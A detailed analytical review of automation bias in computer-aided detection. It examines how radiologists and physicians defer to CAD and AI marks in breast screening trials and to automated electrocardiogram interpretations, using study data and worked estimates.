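Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, makes a related criticism of sensitivity. Registries count a cancer as missed only if it is diagnosed within a year and before the next screen. If the next screen finds it, the earlier mammogram counts as correctly read. In Nishikawa's example, this rule would give radiologists 100% sensitivity with or without CAD.

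Levman's own example is less extreme. A centre finds 800 cancers in a year and another 200 are diagnosed between screens, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. With CAD it finds 100 more that would otherwise have been missed until the next screen, but measured sensitivity rises only to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100). If the earlier figure had included those 100 misses, it would have been 72.7%, and the improvement would have been nine points instead of two.

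This is a good reason not to treat a small difference in sensitivity as proof of a small benefit. But Levman also suggests that the problem may explain why the 2011 study reported lower sensitivity with CAD than in the comparison group. His example does not support that, because the hidden misses make a gain look smaller without turning it into a loss. The fall in sensitivity among Lehman's 107 radiologists therefore needs another explanation, such as chance, differences between sites or real harm. Hidden misses can also conceal harm. If CAD fails to mark a visible cancer, the radiologist passes it as a result, and the next screen finds it, the registry counts the first reading as correct.

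Nishikawa, one of CAD's main defenders, recommends looking at the size and stage of cancers instead, since earlier detection should improve both. The evidence on these measures is mixed. Fenton's 2011 study found no improvement, while the 2013 study found that CAD was associated with earlier stages in older women.

Defenders of CAD put more weight on studies in which radiologists recorded a decision in ordinary practice, looked at the CAD marks and then decided again. These studies compare the same radiologist's decisions on the same mammogram, a comparison that cannot be made from registry data. Birdwell, who had run one such study, argued in 2009 that most of the evidence supported CAD. Nishikawa combined seven of these studies and found that CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, so the share of recalled women who had cancer barely changed.

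They are poorly suited to detecting automation bias, however. As in Cole's experiment, expecting the marks may have weakened the first reading, which Nishikawa acknowledges. If so, CAD gets credit for cancers that a careful unaided reading would have found. And if radiologists follow the label, they can add a recall after seeing the marks but cannot withdraw one, so CAD can appear to help or make no difference, but not to cause harm.

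Defenders also cited a 2008 study by Matthew Gromet, which compared single readers using CAD with the first of two readers at a large practice in North Carolina. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* presents it as a rebuttal to Fenton, and Levman gives the gain in sensitivity as 9%. The comparison could favour CAD, because a first reader who expects a colleague to check the mammogram may be less careful than one who reads it alone.

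Fenton suggested a way to reconcile the two sides. Radiologists in a study follow the protocol, while those in a busy clinic may look at the marks too early or use them carelessly. If so, CAD can help when radiologists use it as intended, but the registries show its average effect on the care women received.

### What CAD cost and how Medicare changed its payment

By 2015, Medicare paid roughly $7 for CAD on each mammogram, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues used such payments to calculate their nationwide figure of over $400 million a year. At $7 to $20 per woman, CAD would cost $7,000 to $20,000 for each extra cancer found, even with the 20% gain. With a 5% gain, it would cost roughly four times as much. Neither figure includes the extra recalls and biopsies. In 2007, Fenton's team included these follow-up costs and estimated that using CAD nationwide would add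 $550 million a year.

Radiologists had reasons besides money to keep using CAD. In an editorial that Yee quotes, the statistician Donald Berry noted that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography equipment and that its marks comforted readers, perhaps wrongly. He added that the presence or absence of marks might be an effective defence in a malpractice suit. If so, a radiologist who was unsure about an unmarked feature had a legal reason, as well as a statistical one, to dismiss it.

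Medicare's payment for CAD, $16.50 in 2008, had already fallen. In an editorial on Lehman's study, quoted by Imaging Technology News (2015), Fenton questioned whether society should keep paying for CAD. Since 2017, US billing codes for mammography have included CAD when a radiologist uses it, so Medicare pays the same amount with or without it.

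## Trials and programme data on newer AI in breast screening

In US records, older CAD sometimes raised recalls without clearly increasing the number of cancers found. With newer deep-learning systems, radiologists found more cancers in a Swedish randomised trial and in large German, Spanish and US studies of live screening. Those totals do not measure how radiologists handled the cancers that the AI missed, the cases in which laboratory experiments found harm.

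### How the score decided who read each mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned half of them to AI-supported reading and half to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

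Radiologists could see the score in their worklist and beside the images. The software also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to turn the marks on at the end of their reading, and to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists therefore saw the marks in the order that the FDA had laid down for older CAD, but they saw the score earlier. A radiologist who opened an examination with a score of 3 already knew that the AI had rated the risk of cancer as low and that no second radiologist would check the examination. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers. They expected readers to be less willing to recall women when cancer was unlikely and more willing when it was likely, much as the rational reader described earlier would be.

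The marks were also rarer than ImageChecker's, which appeared on most normal mammograms. Among the first 80,000 women, only 23% of examinations in the AI group scored high enough to have any marks. One in 14 women with a score of 10 had cancer, so radiologists had good reason to take a high score seriously, but they did not automatically recall women who had one. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

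### More cancers found, and no more interval cancers

The screening results below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The last three rows come from the trial's final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

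| MASAI | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and the number of readings fell by 44%. Each extra cancer found came with about one extra recall, compared with the 157 that Fenton's team estimated for older CAD in 2007.

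The comparison was demanding because most women in the AI group had one reader, while those in the other group had two. But the trial had no group with a single reader and no AI, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks, the scores or the extra attention to high-risk examinations.

Interval cancers are the most relevant outcome for measuring harmful deference to AI. If a radiologist passes a visible cancer because the AI gave it a low score, the woman counts as correctly cleared until her cancer is diagnosed. The detection rate can still rise if the AI helps with other cancers, and the false-positive rate counts only women recalled without cancer. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive, so missing them does more harm.

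The measure is imperfect because it includes cancers that were invisible at screening and leaves out wrongly dismissed cancers that are found only at the next screen.

In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it does not establish a reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), though the researchers present these as descriptive figures.

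Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. By the end of follow-up, the AI group had 420 cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made the numbers similar. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced at a later screen, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also have contributed to the difference.

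### Cancers with low scores

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found only six cancers in the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7. They might have found more without the reassuring scores, but the researchers did not run the AI on the other group's mammograms, so there was nothing to compare this number with.

Lång and colleagues wrote that the AI did not seem to introduce harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed. That rate is evidence about errors of commission but not about errors of omission, which would have appeared as missed cancers.

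The final report's abstract does not break down the interval cancers by AI score. When the report appeared in January 2026, Lång said that her team was running the AI on the other group's mammograms to compare low-risk and high-risk examinations (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). The team was also checking which interval cancers had been visible at screening.

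The Spanish AITIC trial assessed each of 31,301 examinations both with and without the AI system Transpara. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI method, Transpara cleared every examination it scored 1 to 7, with no human reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* reports that the standard method found 198 cancers and the AI method found 228, with 64% fewer readings. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase.

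Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers, including 24 that the AI method missed. Eleven of these 24 had low AI scores, so no radiologist saw them under the AI method. The other 13 scored 8 or more, but two radiologists cleared them despite having AI support. Relying entirely on low scores to rule out cancer would therefore have missed 11 of the 198 cancers. The AI method still found more cancers overall, because it detected 54 that double reading missed.

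Nine of the 11 low-scored cancers were on tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a layered image of the breast. On ordinary mammograms, the Spanish radiologists working without AI found two cancers in about 10,800 low-scored examinations, or 0.19 per 1,000. MASAI's radiologists, who saw the low scores and mostly read alone, found six cancers, or 0.20 per 1,000 low-scored examinations. Severe deference to the AI should have made MASAI's rate clearly lower. But both counts are small, and the Spanish women were older on average and more likely to be recalled, so MASAI's radiologists could easily have missed half the low-scored cancers without this comparison showing it.

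Some types of cancer may be more likely to be missed when AI is used. In MASAI, screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group (31 compared with 40), although it found more of most other types. Lobular cancers can be subtle on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier retrospective study did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. If the difference is real, it would be an example of the transfer of risk between patients that Alberdi and colleagues described.

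In two reviews of missed cancers, AI failed to locate most of the cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 interval cancers and only the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers missed in women who had previous breast surgery or small metal clips left by a biopsy, and the AI located three. Magnetic resonance imaging detected half of the 18, so some may have been impossible to see on a mammogram. Neither review compared readers with and without AI, so neither can show whether a low score caused a miss.

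### A "normal" tag and a late alert in Germany

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspected location, and the radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

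Radiologists therefore saw the "normal" tag before reading an examination and the alert only afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues say that the late alert limits automation bias, and acknowledge that the tag may discourage needless recalls through that same bias. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations with the tag and 30 seconds to read those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that difference is expected because the tagged images were easier, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI.

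Every woman still had two readers. An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of them submitted a report through the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination and could see the tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to get through examinations tagged "normal" quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more low-risk women in the AI group and made the AI look less useful than it was. The raw detection rates were close, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

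Splitting the published counts by tag removes most of this distortion.

| Cancers found in PRAIM, before adjustment | AI group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 20 of 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 of 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) |
| Not tagged "normal" | 1,659 of 105,848 (15.7 per 1,000) | 1,177 of 93,915 (12.5 per 1,000) |

If both groups had contained the same share of tagged examinations, these rates would give about 6.9 and 5.6 cancers per 1,000 overall, close to the adjusted result. Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for which radiologists read each examination. Other selection could remain, for example if radiologists switched software for particularly worrying images, but the researchers' checks found little sign of remaining bias.

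The first row of the table shows the pattern that harmful deference would produce. When the AI wrongly tagged a cancer as "normal", radiologists in the AI group seem to have been little more than half as likely to find it as those in the other group. At the other group's rates, they would have found about 16 more cancers among the tagged examinations and about 330 fewer among the rest. A programme can therefore improve substantially while its readers get worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses. In terms of the balance formula, the AI's misses were such a small share of all cancers that even a large drop in their detection hardly affected the total.

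This is weak evidence of deference, however. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to almost exactly 1. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than the other group did (1.23% compared with 1.08%). Readers who trusted the tag too much should have recalled fewer. They may have recalled the wrong women, or the gap may be due to chance. A radiologist who noticed something on a tagged examination may also have switched to the usual software before reporting it, which would have moved any cancer into the other group.

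The safety net's alerts were much more informative than older CAD's prompts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 ended in a diagnosis. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they say that all 204 would otherwise have been missed. They also did not know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, and they published the study before interval cancers could be counted in follow-up.

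### General radiologists and specialists in the United States

In the United States, the single radiologist who reads a mammogram is often not a breast specialist. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 examined more than 577,000 mammograms read by 95 radiologists at 109 US sites, according to a release from DeepHealth, which makes the AI software (Axente (2026), *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). The study's lead author, Matthew McCabe, works for DeepHealth.

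Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with AI marks and scores. If they did not recall a woman whose mammogram the AI had flagged as suspicious, a breast specialist reviewed it. With AI, detection by the 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, similar to the 4.76 per 1,000 for the 35 specialists with AI. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly with AI.

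Recalls by the general radiologists rose from 9.06% to 10.40%, or about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. That ratio is far higher than in MASAI but far lower than Fenton's team estimated for older CAD. Because the study compared the new workflow with an earlier baseline, other changes over time could have affected the results. The effects of the AI on the first radiologist and of the specialist's review also can't be separated. The radiologists knew about the review, which may have changed how readily they recalled women.

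McCabe and colleagues had no data on interval cancers or false negatives, so their study does not show whether general radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI scored low. The risk may be greater for general radiologists than for specialists, since less expert readers tended to follow wrong advice more often in experiments. The general radiologists in this study had been in practice longer, though, with a median of 19 years compared with 11 for the specialists.

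ASSURE, an earlier study of the same software, found 21.6% more cancers than standard care, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%*. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). Neither result shows what happened to the cancers that the AI scored low.

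AuntMinnie's *AI approach could improve DBT efficiency* describes a comparison of tomosynthesis before and after AI was introduced. Cancer detection rose from 5.8 to 6.5 per 1,000 and missed cancers fell from 1.2 to 1.1, but neither change was significant. The radiologists also had fewer images to look at once AI was in use, so the AI was not the only difference.

### How workflow changes the cost of a machine error

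When AI gives a cancer a low score, the risk of missing it depends on how many people still read the mammogram and whether they know the score. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, for example, two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not influence either of them. A high score could send a case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

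In Taib and colleagues' laboratory study, readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read without its output, and 39% when they saw it. The table applies those figures to 100 visible cancers that the AI has scored low. It assumes that two readers miss cancers independently, which somewhat overstates the benefit of a second reader.

| Who reads the low-scored examination | Cancers found, out of 100 | Closest example |
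|---|---|---|
| Two readers who do not see the AI's output | 92 | ScreenTrustCAD |
| Two readers who both see it | 63 | PRAIM, when both used the AI |
| One reader who does not see it | 71 | US screening without AI |
| One reader who sees it | 39 | MASAI, US screening with AI |
| Nobody | 0 | AITIC |

In the United States, adding AI would lower the number of cancers found from 71 to 39. In a European programme that switched to MASAI's method, the number would fall from 92 to 39, and 21 of those 53 losses would occur even if the AI score had no effect on the remaining reader. Triage makes AI errors more harmful because it removes the second reader from the cases in which the AI has failed. The actual losses are probably smaller, since Taib's set contained unusually many missed cancers that readers could see.

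Such cancers are also rare, so triage can still be worthwhile. It frees radiologists to read other examinations, and programmes can choose how much risk to accept. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the workload saved depends on the threshold the operator sets. If MASAI had also given a second reader to women who scored 8 or 9, the saving in the first 80,000 women would have fallen from 44% to about 37%.

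The second reader may help less than the arithmetic suggests. Sarah Verboom, the lead researcher of a Dutch study, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. If people and software find the same images difficult, two readers will often miss a cancer that the AI missed.

False alarms probably do less harm in most of these workflows. In MASAI, a high score brought in a second radiologist, who could help reject a false finding. An alert after reading takes little time to check and comes too late to narrow the radiologist's first search to one place. But PRAIM's alerts and the American specialist review both depend on the AI finding something suspicious, so they do not help detect a cancer that it scored low. A radiologist who relies on them to catch mistakes may search less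 carefully, as some readers did when they expected prompts from older CAD.

AI could do more harm as an arbitrator between two readers than in the other workflows, where a low score can only discourage a radiologist from recalling a woman. As an arbitrator, it could mistakenly overrule a radiologist who has already found the cancer. *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes a British evaluation of AI arbitration among 50,000 women, in which AI performed about as well as human arbitrators.

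The harm from an AI error may also change as radiologists get used to a system. MASAI's advantage in detection rose from 20% in the first analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists' growing trust in the AI may partly explain this. More trust would help when the AI flags a cancer but do harm when it misses one. Lång and colleagues had warned that good trial results could encourage over-reliance.

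## What clinical records show when the computer misreads an electrocardiogram

Many electrocardiogram archives keep the computer's output with the tracing, unlike the US screening registries. Experts can therefore re-read a tracing later and check the patient's notes to see what the doctor did when the computer was wrong.

### Why reported error rates run from 2% to 39%

The highest error rate mentioned earlier, 39%, comes from *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded electrocardiograms from 526 adults with various heart complaints. Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists checked them without seeing the computer's interpretation.

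The paper reports 319 correct interpretations and 208 wrong ones, which makes 527, one more than the number of patients. It sorts the errors by type for only 193 tracings and does not explain the other 15. If 193 is the right number of errors, the error rate is 37%, so the mismatch hardly affects the overall result.

The abstract's figure of 22.3% for ischaemia that the computer missed is a share of the 193 misread tracings (43 of them), and amounts to about 8% of all the patients. For false diagnoses of rhythm disorders, the abstract gives 28% but the paper's table gives 21.2%. The computer reported something false on 111 of the 193 tracings and missed something on 112, so it did both on 30.

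The lowest rate, 2.2%, comes from the 50,000 Japanese check-up tracings, most of which presumably came from healthy people, on whom programs do best. The Toronto emergency physician Jesse McLaren (2022) cites a study in which the computer was right for 95% of tracings with sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, but only 53.5% of the rest. At those rates, a program would get the rhythm wrong on about 6% of tracings if 2% of patients had an abnormal rhythm, and on about 17% if 30% did. The computer also did worse on older people in the study by Kraik and colleagues, misreading 46% of tracings from people aged 60 or over and 32% from younger people.

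The type of error also depends on the patients, because a program has more chances to raise false alarms among healthy people and to miss disease among sick ones. At the Japanese check-ups, the most common errors were false diagnoses of a heart attack, at 29%. Only 5% of errors involved atrial fibrillation, and most of those were false alarms. But when Katoh and colleagues looked at 272 consecutive errors from a cardiology clinic, 19% were cases of atrial fibrillation that the computer had missed.

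Researchers also differ in what they count as an error. A printout can contain several statements, and the 39% includes tracings on which the computer got only a minor feature wrong, such as the heart's electrical axis. The Japanese reviewers collected tracings with a diagnosis they judged "inappropriate", which gave them more freedom to leave out trivial errors.

### From a false label to an unneeded drug

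Lindow and colleagues used a narrower measure, the share of the computer's atrial fibrillation and flutter labels that were wrong. In the first half of 2016, 31 Swedish health centres recorded electrocardiograms from about 13,000 patients, and the computer gave 988 of them one of these labels. Experts re-read the tracings and found 89 false labels, or 9%. Flutter labels were wrong more often than fibrillation labels (34% compared with 7%).

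The program gave a false label to fewer than 1% of the roughly 12,000 patients who had neither disorder, so the 9% error rate makes it look worse than it was. Its labels could still be much less reliable at check-ups. If 50 of 10,000 people checked had atrial fibrillation, the program would produce at most 50 correct labels and about 73 false ones, so a doctor who accepted every label would be wrong more often than right.

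For *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) re-read 2,298 hospital tracings that the computer had labelled atrial fibrillation, then checked the records of patients whose tracings were mislabelled.

| Patients | Lindow and colleagues, health centres | Bogun and colleagues, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Computer gave the label | 988 | 1,085 |
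| Label was false | 89 (9%) | 382 (35%) |
| Doctor did not correct it | 36 of 77 with a recorded reading (47%) | 92 of 382 (24%) |
| Doctor then prescribed unneeded drugs | 12 of 36 (33%) | 39 of 92 (42%) |

The Swedish doctors' own readings were missing for 12 of the 89 patients, so the true share of uncorrected errors could be between 40% and 54%. The 12 prescriptions in the last row are for anticoagulants, while the hospital figure also includes drugs that control the heart's rhythm.

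At the hospital, 35% of the patients whom the computer labeled as having atrial fibrillation had received a false label, but only 19% of the labeled tracings were wrong. The share is probably lower for tracings because people who really have atrial fibrillation get the label repeatedly.

About one false label in seven led to unneeded anticoagulants in Sweden, and about one in ten led to unneeded drugs in the hospital. The hospital doctors corrected more of the errors, but doctors who accepted a false label were about equally likely to prescribe in both places.

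Besides drug treatment, the misreadings in the hospital led to unnecessary tests for 90 patients and a diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes, for 43. This diagnosis is hard to disprove because doctors expect normal tracings between episodes. In Sweden, doctors referred ten patients to an emergency department because of the false label. Five of the 12 patients on anticoagulants later received the correct diagnosis, some through the regional service that supervises these drugs. Lindow and colleagues suggest that this service should re-read the electrocardiogram of every patient who starts treatment.

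The researchers found no major bleeding in those 12 patients' records, but this is little reassurance. They cite rates of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds a year per 100 patients on anticoagulants, so a group of 12 would average only one every two or three years.

These records do not show how much of the acceptance was automation bias, because they contain no unaided readings for comparison. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the label every time. This suggests a specialist could have caught many of the other errors, although doctors may have asked for help mainly when the label looked doubtful.

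The Swedish researchers also checked the records only of patients with false labels, so they could not tell how often doctors rejected correct ones. Doctors removed at least 41 false labels. If they also rejected 5% of the 899 correct labels, about 45 people with atrial fibrillation or flutter would have gone undiagnosed. Checking the computer's labels would then have replaced false labels with missed diagnoses, which could be more harmful because untreated atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke.

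### Why accepting the computer's reading does not prove bias

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers far more tracings, 159,630 recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. It compares the computer's text with the final report and finds that physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. Any difference in wording counted as a change, and nobody re-read the tracings to check whether the computer or the physician was right.

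To look for automation bias, researchers would first need to know which of the computer's reports were wrong, not just how often physicians accepted them. Suppose two physicians each review 100 reports, of which 20 are wrong. One corrects all 20, while the other corrects ten and makes ten correct ones wrong. Both have accepted 80% of the computer's reports, but the first has left no wrong reports and the second has left 20.

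The same problem affects the finding that physicians with less than 15 years' experience accepted more reports than their seniors. The less experienced physicians may have deferred more to the computer, but they may also have had fewer errors to correct. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011 and 2012 but 18.4% in 2023, by which time the hospital had newer versions of the software. If junior physicians read more of the recent tracings, they would have changed a smaller share of reports even while checking as carefully as their seniors.

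A few physicians could also have shaped the result. Half of the tracings came from eight physicians who read so many that the researchers took a random sample of 10,000 from each. The researchers also excluded physicians who changed an extremely high share of their reports, such as more than 95%.

Physicians deleted terms related to ischaemia or heart attacks, such as "inferior infarct", 7,290 times and added them 869 times. The paper gives deletion rates of 32% for "inferior infarct" and 44.6% for "anterior infarct", but its counts show that these rates cover only reports that physicians changed in some way. The rates across all reports with these terms would be lower.

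Programs may produce more false alarms than missed findings, especially if developers set broad criteria. Physicians may also find it easier to check a statement on the page than to search for a finding the computer left out, as with marked and unmarked areas on a mammogram. Having experts re-read the unchanged reports could show how many of the computer's omissions the physicians had missed.

Physicians did add some findings often. They added the most common one, "prolonged QT interval", to 2,565 reports. It is a sign of slow electrical recovery that can precede dangerous rhythms. A false computer statement can influence treatment even when the doctor's written reading stays the same, as happened among Southern and Arnsten's residents, but the archive contains no information about treatment.

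### Tracings labelled "normal" during a heart attack

The American Heart Association recommends that a clinician look at the electrocardiogram of anyone with chest pain within ten minutes of arrival, to check for STEMI. In a busy emergency department, this constantly interrupts doctors. Some researchers have therefore proposed that tracings the computer labels "normal" could wait until the doctor sees the patient. This policy would rely on the computer to flag abnormal tracings, and a false "normal" could delay treatment while heart muscle is dying.

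*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (2017) examined tracings at the University of North Carolina that the computer had labelled normal. According to REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, there were 222 such tracings, and a cardiologist disagreed with the computer on 13 of them. Emergency physicians judged that only one of the 13 would have changed how urgently staff treated the patient. In a larger study by Winters and colleagues, summarised by Clay Smith, cardiologists' readings differed from the computer's in a clinically significant way on 60 of 989 "normal" tracings.

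In the largest of these studies, *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023), none of the 2,275 patients with such a label had a final diagnosis of STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. The researchers estimated a 100% probability that a patient with this label does not have STEMI, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%.

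That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because few patients at triage are having a heart attack. If 5 in 1,000 have a blocked coronary artery, a program that printed "normal" at random would be right about 99.5% of the time. Finding no cases among 2,275 patients is better evidence, since random labels would have included about 11 blocked arteries.

However, in this study an emergency physician saw every tracing immediately, so it tested the effect of the label but not the effect of waiting for a physician. The researchers did not follow patients after they left hospital. They also caution that the study did not directly address blocked arteries that do not produce the STEMI pattern.

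The dispute is mainly about those blockages. Critics of the proposal argue that an artery can be completely blocked without raising the ST segment enough to meet the STEMI criteria, and that trained doctors can recognise subtler signs. They also object to using a cardiologist's reading to judge the computer. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) found that cardiologists agreed with 98.7% of 1,051 "normal" labels. Emergency care changed for only three patients. Doctors sent two of them for urgent catheterisation, in which a tube threaded into the heart's arteries can reveal and open a blockage.

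McLaren, in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG*, points to a 68-year-old woman in that study whose final diagnosis was STEMI. The cardiologist who re-read her first tracing without knowing the diagnosis called it normal, so by the study's standard the computer was right. McLaren argues that the standard should be the patient's outcome, including what doctors find in the arteries. This is a strong objection, because a cardiologist and a program that miss the same subtle signs will agree and both be wrong. The cardiologist's report may also not be independent, since McLaren's earlier article cites a study suggesting that cardiologists who re-read tracings for patients they are not treating are more likely to accept the computer's interpretation.

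McLaren also describes a 50-year-old with an hour of chest pain. The computer labelled the tracing "normal", and the first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was normal too. An emergency physician saw signs of a blockage on the tracing and called in the catheterisation team, which found an artery 99% blocked. In another case, the computer labelled the tracing normal, doctors also missed the signs, and 22 hours passed before the patient's artery was reopened.

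Other clinicians have reported similar patients. *Obstructive myocardial infarction with normal automated ECG interpretation* (Herzog and Scavelli, 2024) describes one, and *A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a “normal” ECG in triage*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, discusses a woman whose tracing no physician looked at. These cases show that the error happens, but not how often. When critics published a tracing of this kind, Holmes, Winters and Bing (2022), in *In response to “Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG”*, referred them to the original study's data on patients who had catheterisation.

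To estimate how often the computer misses a heart attack, McLaren and colleagues started with heart attack patients rather than patients whose tracings had been labelled normal. They reviewed seven years of emergency catheterisations for suspected STEMI at two hospitals. Strunk (2024) reports in *Emergent Cath Lab Activations with “Normal” Computer ECG Interpretations* that 394 patients had a culprit artery, and that the computer had labelled the first tracing normal in 16 of them (4.1%). Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 at once. Kusterbeck, in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*, quotes McLaren as saying that these six patients had their blood flow restored sooner.

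The label may have reassured the doctors who missed the other ten, or the signs may have been too faint to see. The review cannot show which, because no doctor read the same tracings without the label. It also leaves out patients for whom nobody called the emergency team, so McLaren considers 4% an underestimate.

The computer can miss a heart attack without calling the tracing normal. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of ambulance tracings in which the computer identified only 58 of 100 STEMIs. For the ones it missed, its most common messages were that the recording was too poor to interpret or that the tracing was abnormal but unconfirmed, either of which would still give a doctor a reason to look.

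The two sides' figures are compatible. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 triage tracings, the computer labels 4,000 normal, about the share at Deutsch's hospital. If 50 of the 10,000 patients have a blocked artery and 4% of those 50 get a normal label, two of the 4,000 labels are dangerously wrong and 99.95% are safe. If doctors read all 4,000 immediately and recognised six in 16 of the blockages, as in McLaren's review, they would catch fewer than one of the two on average. They would do over 5,000 readings for each heart attack treated sooner. That number would fall if the readers were better trained or if the computer actually labelled more than 4% of blockages normal. Whether the readings are worthwhile also depends on how much the interruptions harm other patients.

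One emergency department in north-west England has stopped requiring clinicians to review tracings that the computer reads as normal. In *Accuracy of machine electrocardiogram interpretation and implementation of a de-prioritization protocol*, Stanley, Sonksen and colleagues (2025) report that at least one of two cardiologists agreed with the computer on 94.1% of 153 "normal" tracings, but both agreed on only 69.3%. The researchers judged that the disputed tracings would not have changed any patient's care, but they did not report whether any patient had a heart attack.

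After the change, the average time from an electrocardiogram to arrival in the hospital's same-day care unit fell from 9.9 hours to 3.4. Reading a tracing takes far less than 6.5 hours, so other differences between the two five-day periods probably explain much of the fall. The researchers acknowledge that a new records system made the recorded times less reliable.

### AI that looks for blocked arteries

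Critics of the "normal" label hope that newer AI will find what older programs miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025), Karim, Helseth and colleagues tested the AI program Queen of Hearts on tracings from 42 patients with proven blockages. Older software had labelled at least one tracing from each patient normal. Queen of Hearts identified a blockage on the first tracing in 34 patients (81%).

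The selection of patients favoured the AI. Most of the cases came from a blog by Stephen Smith, one of the paper's authors. He had recognised the blockage on every patient's tracing, so the set contained no blockages that an expert could not see. It included only patients on whom the older software had failed at least once. Every patient had a blockage, so the study could not measure false alarms. One of the authors works for the program's developer.

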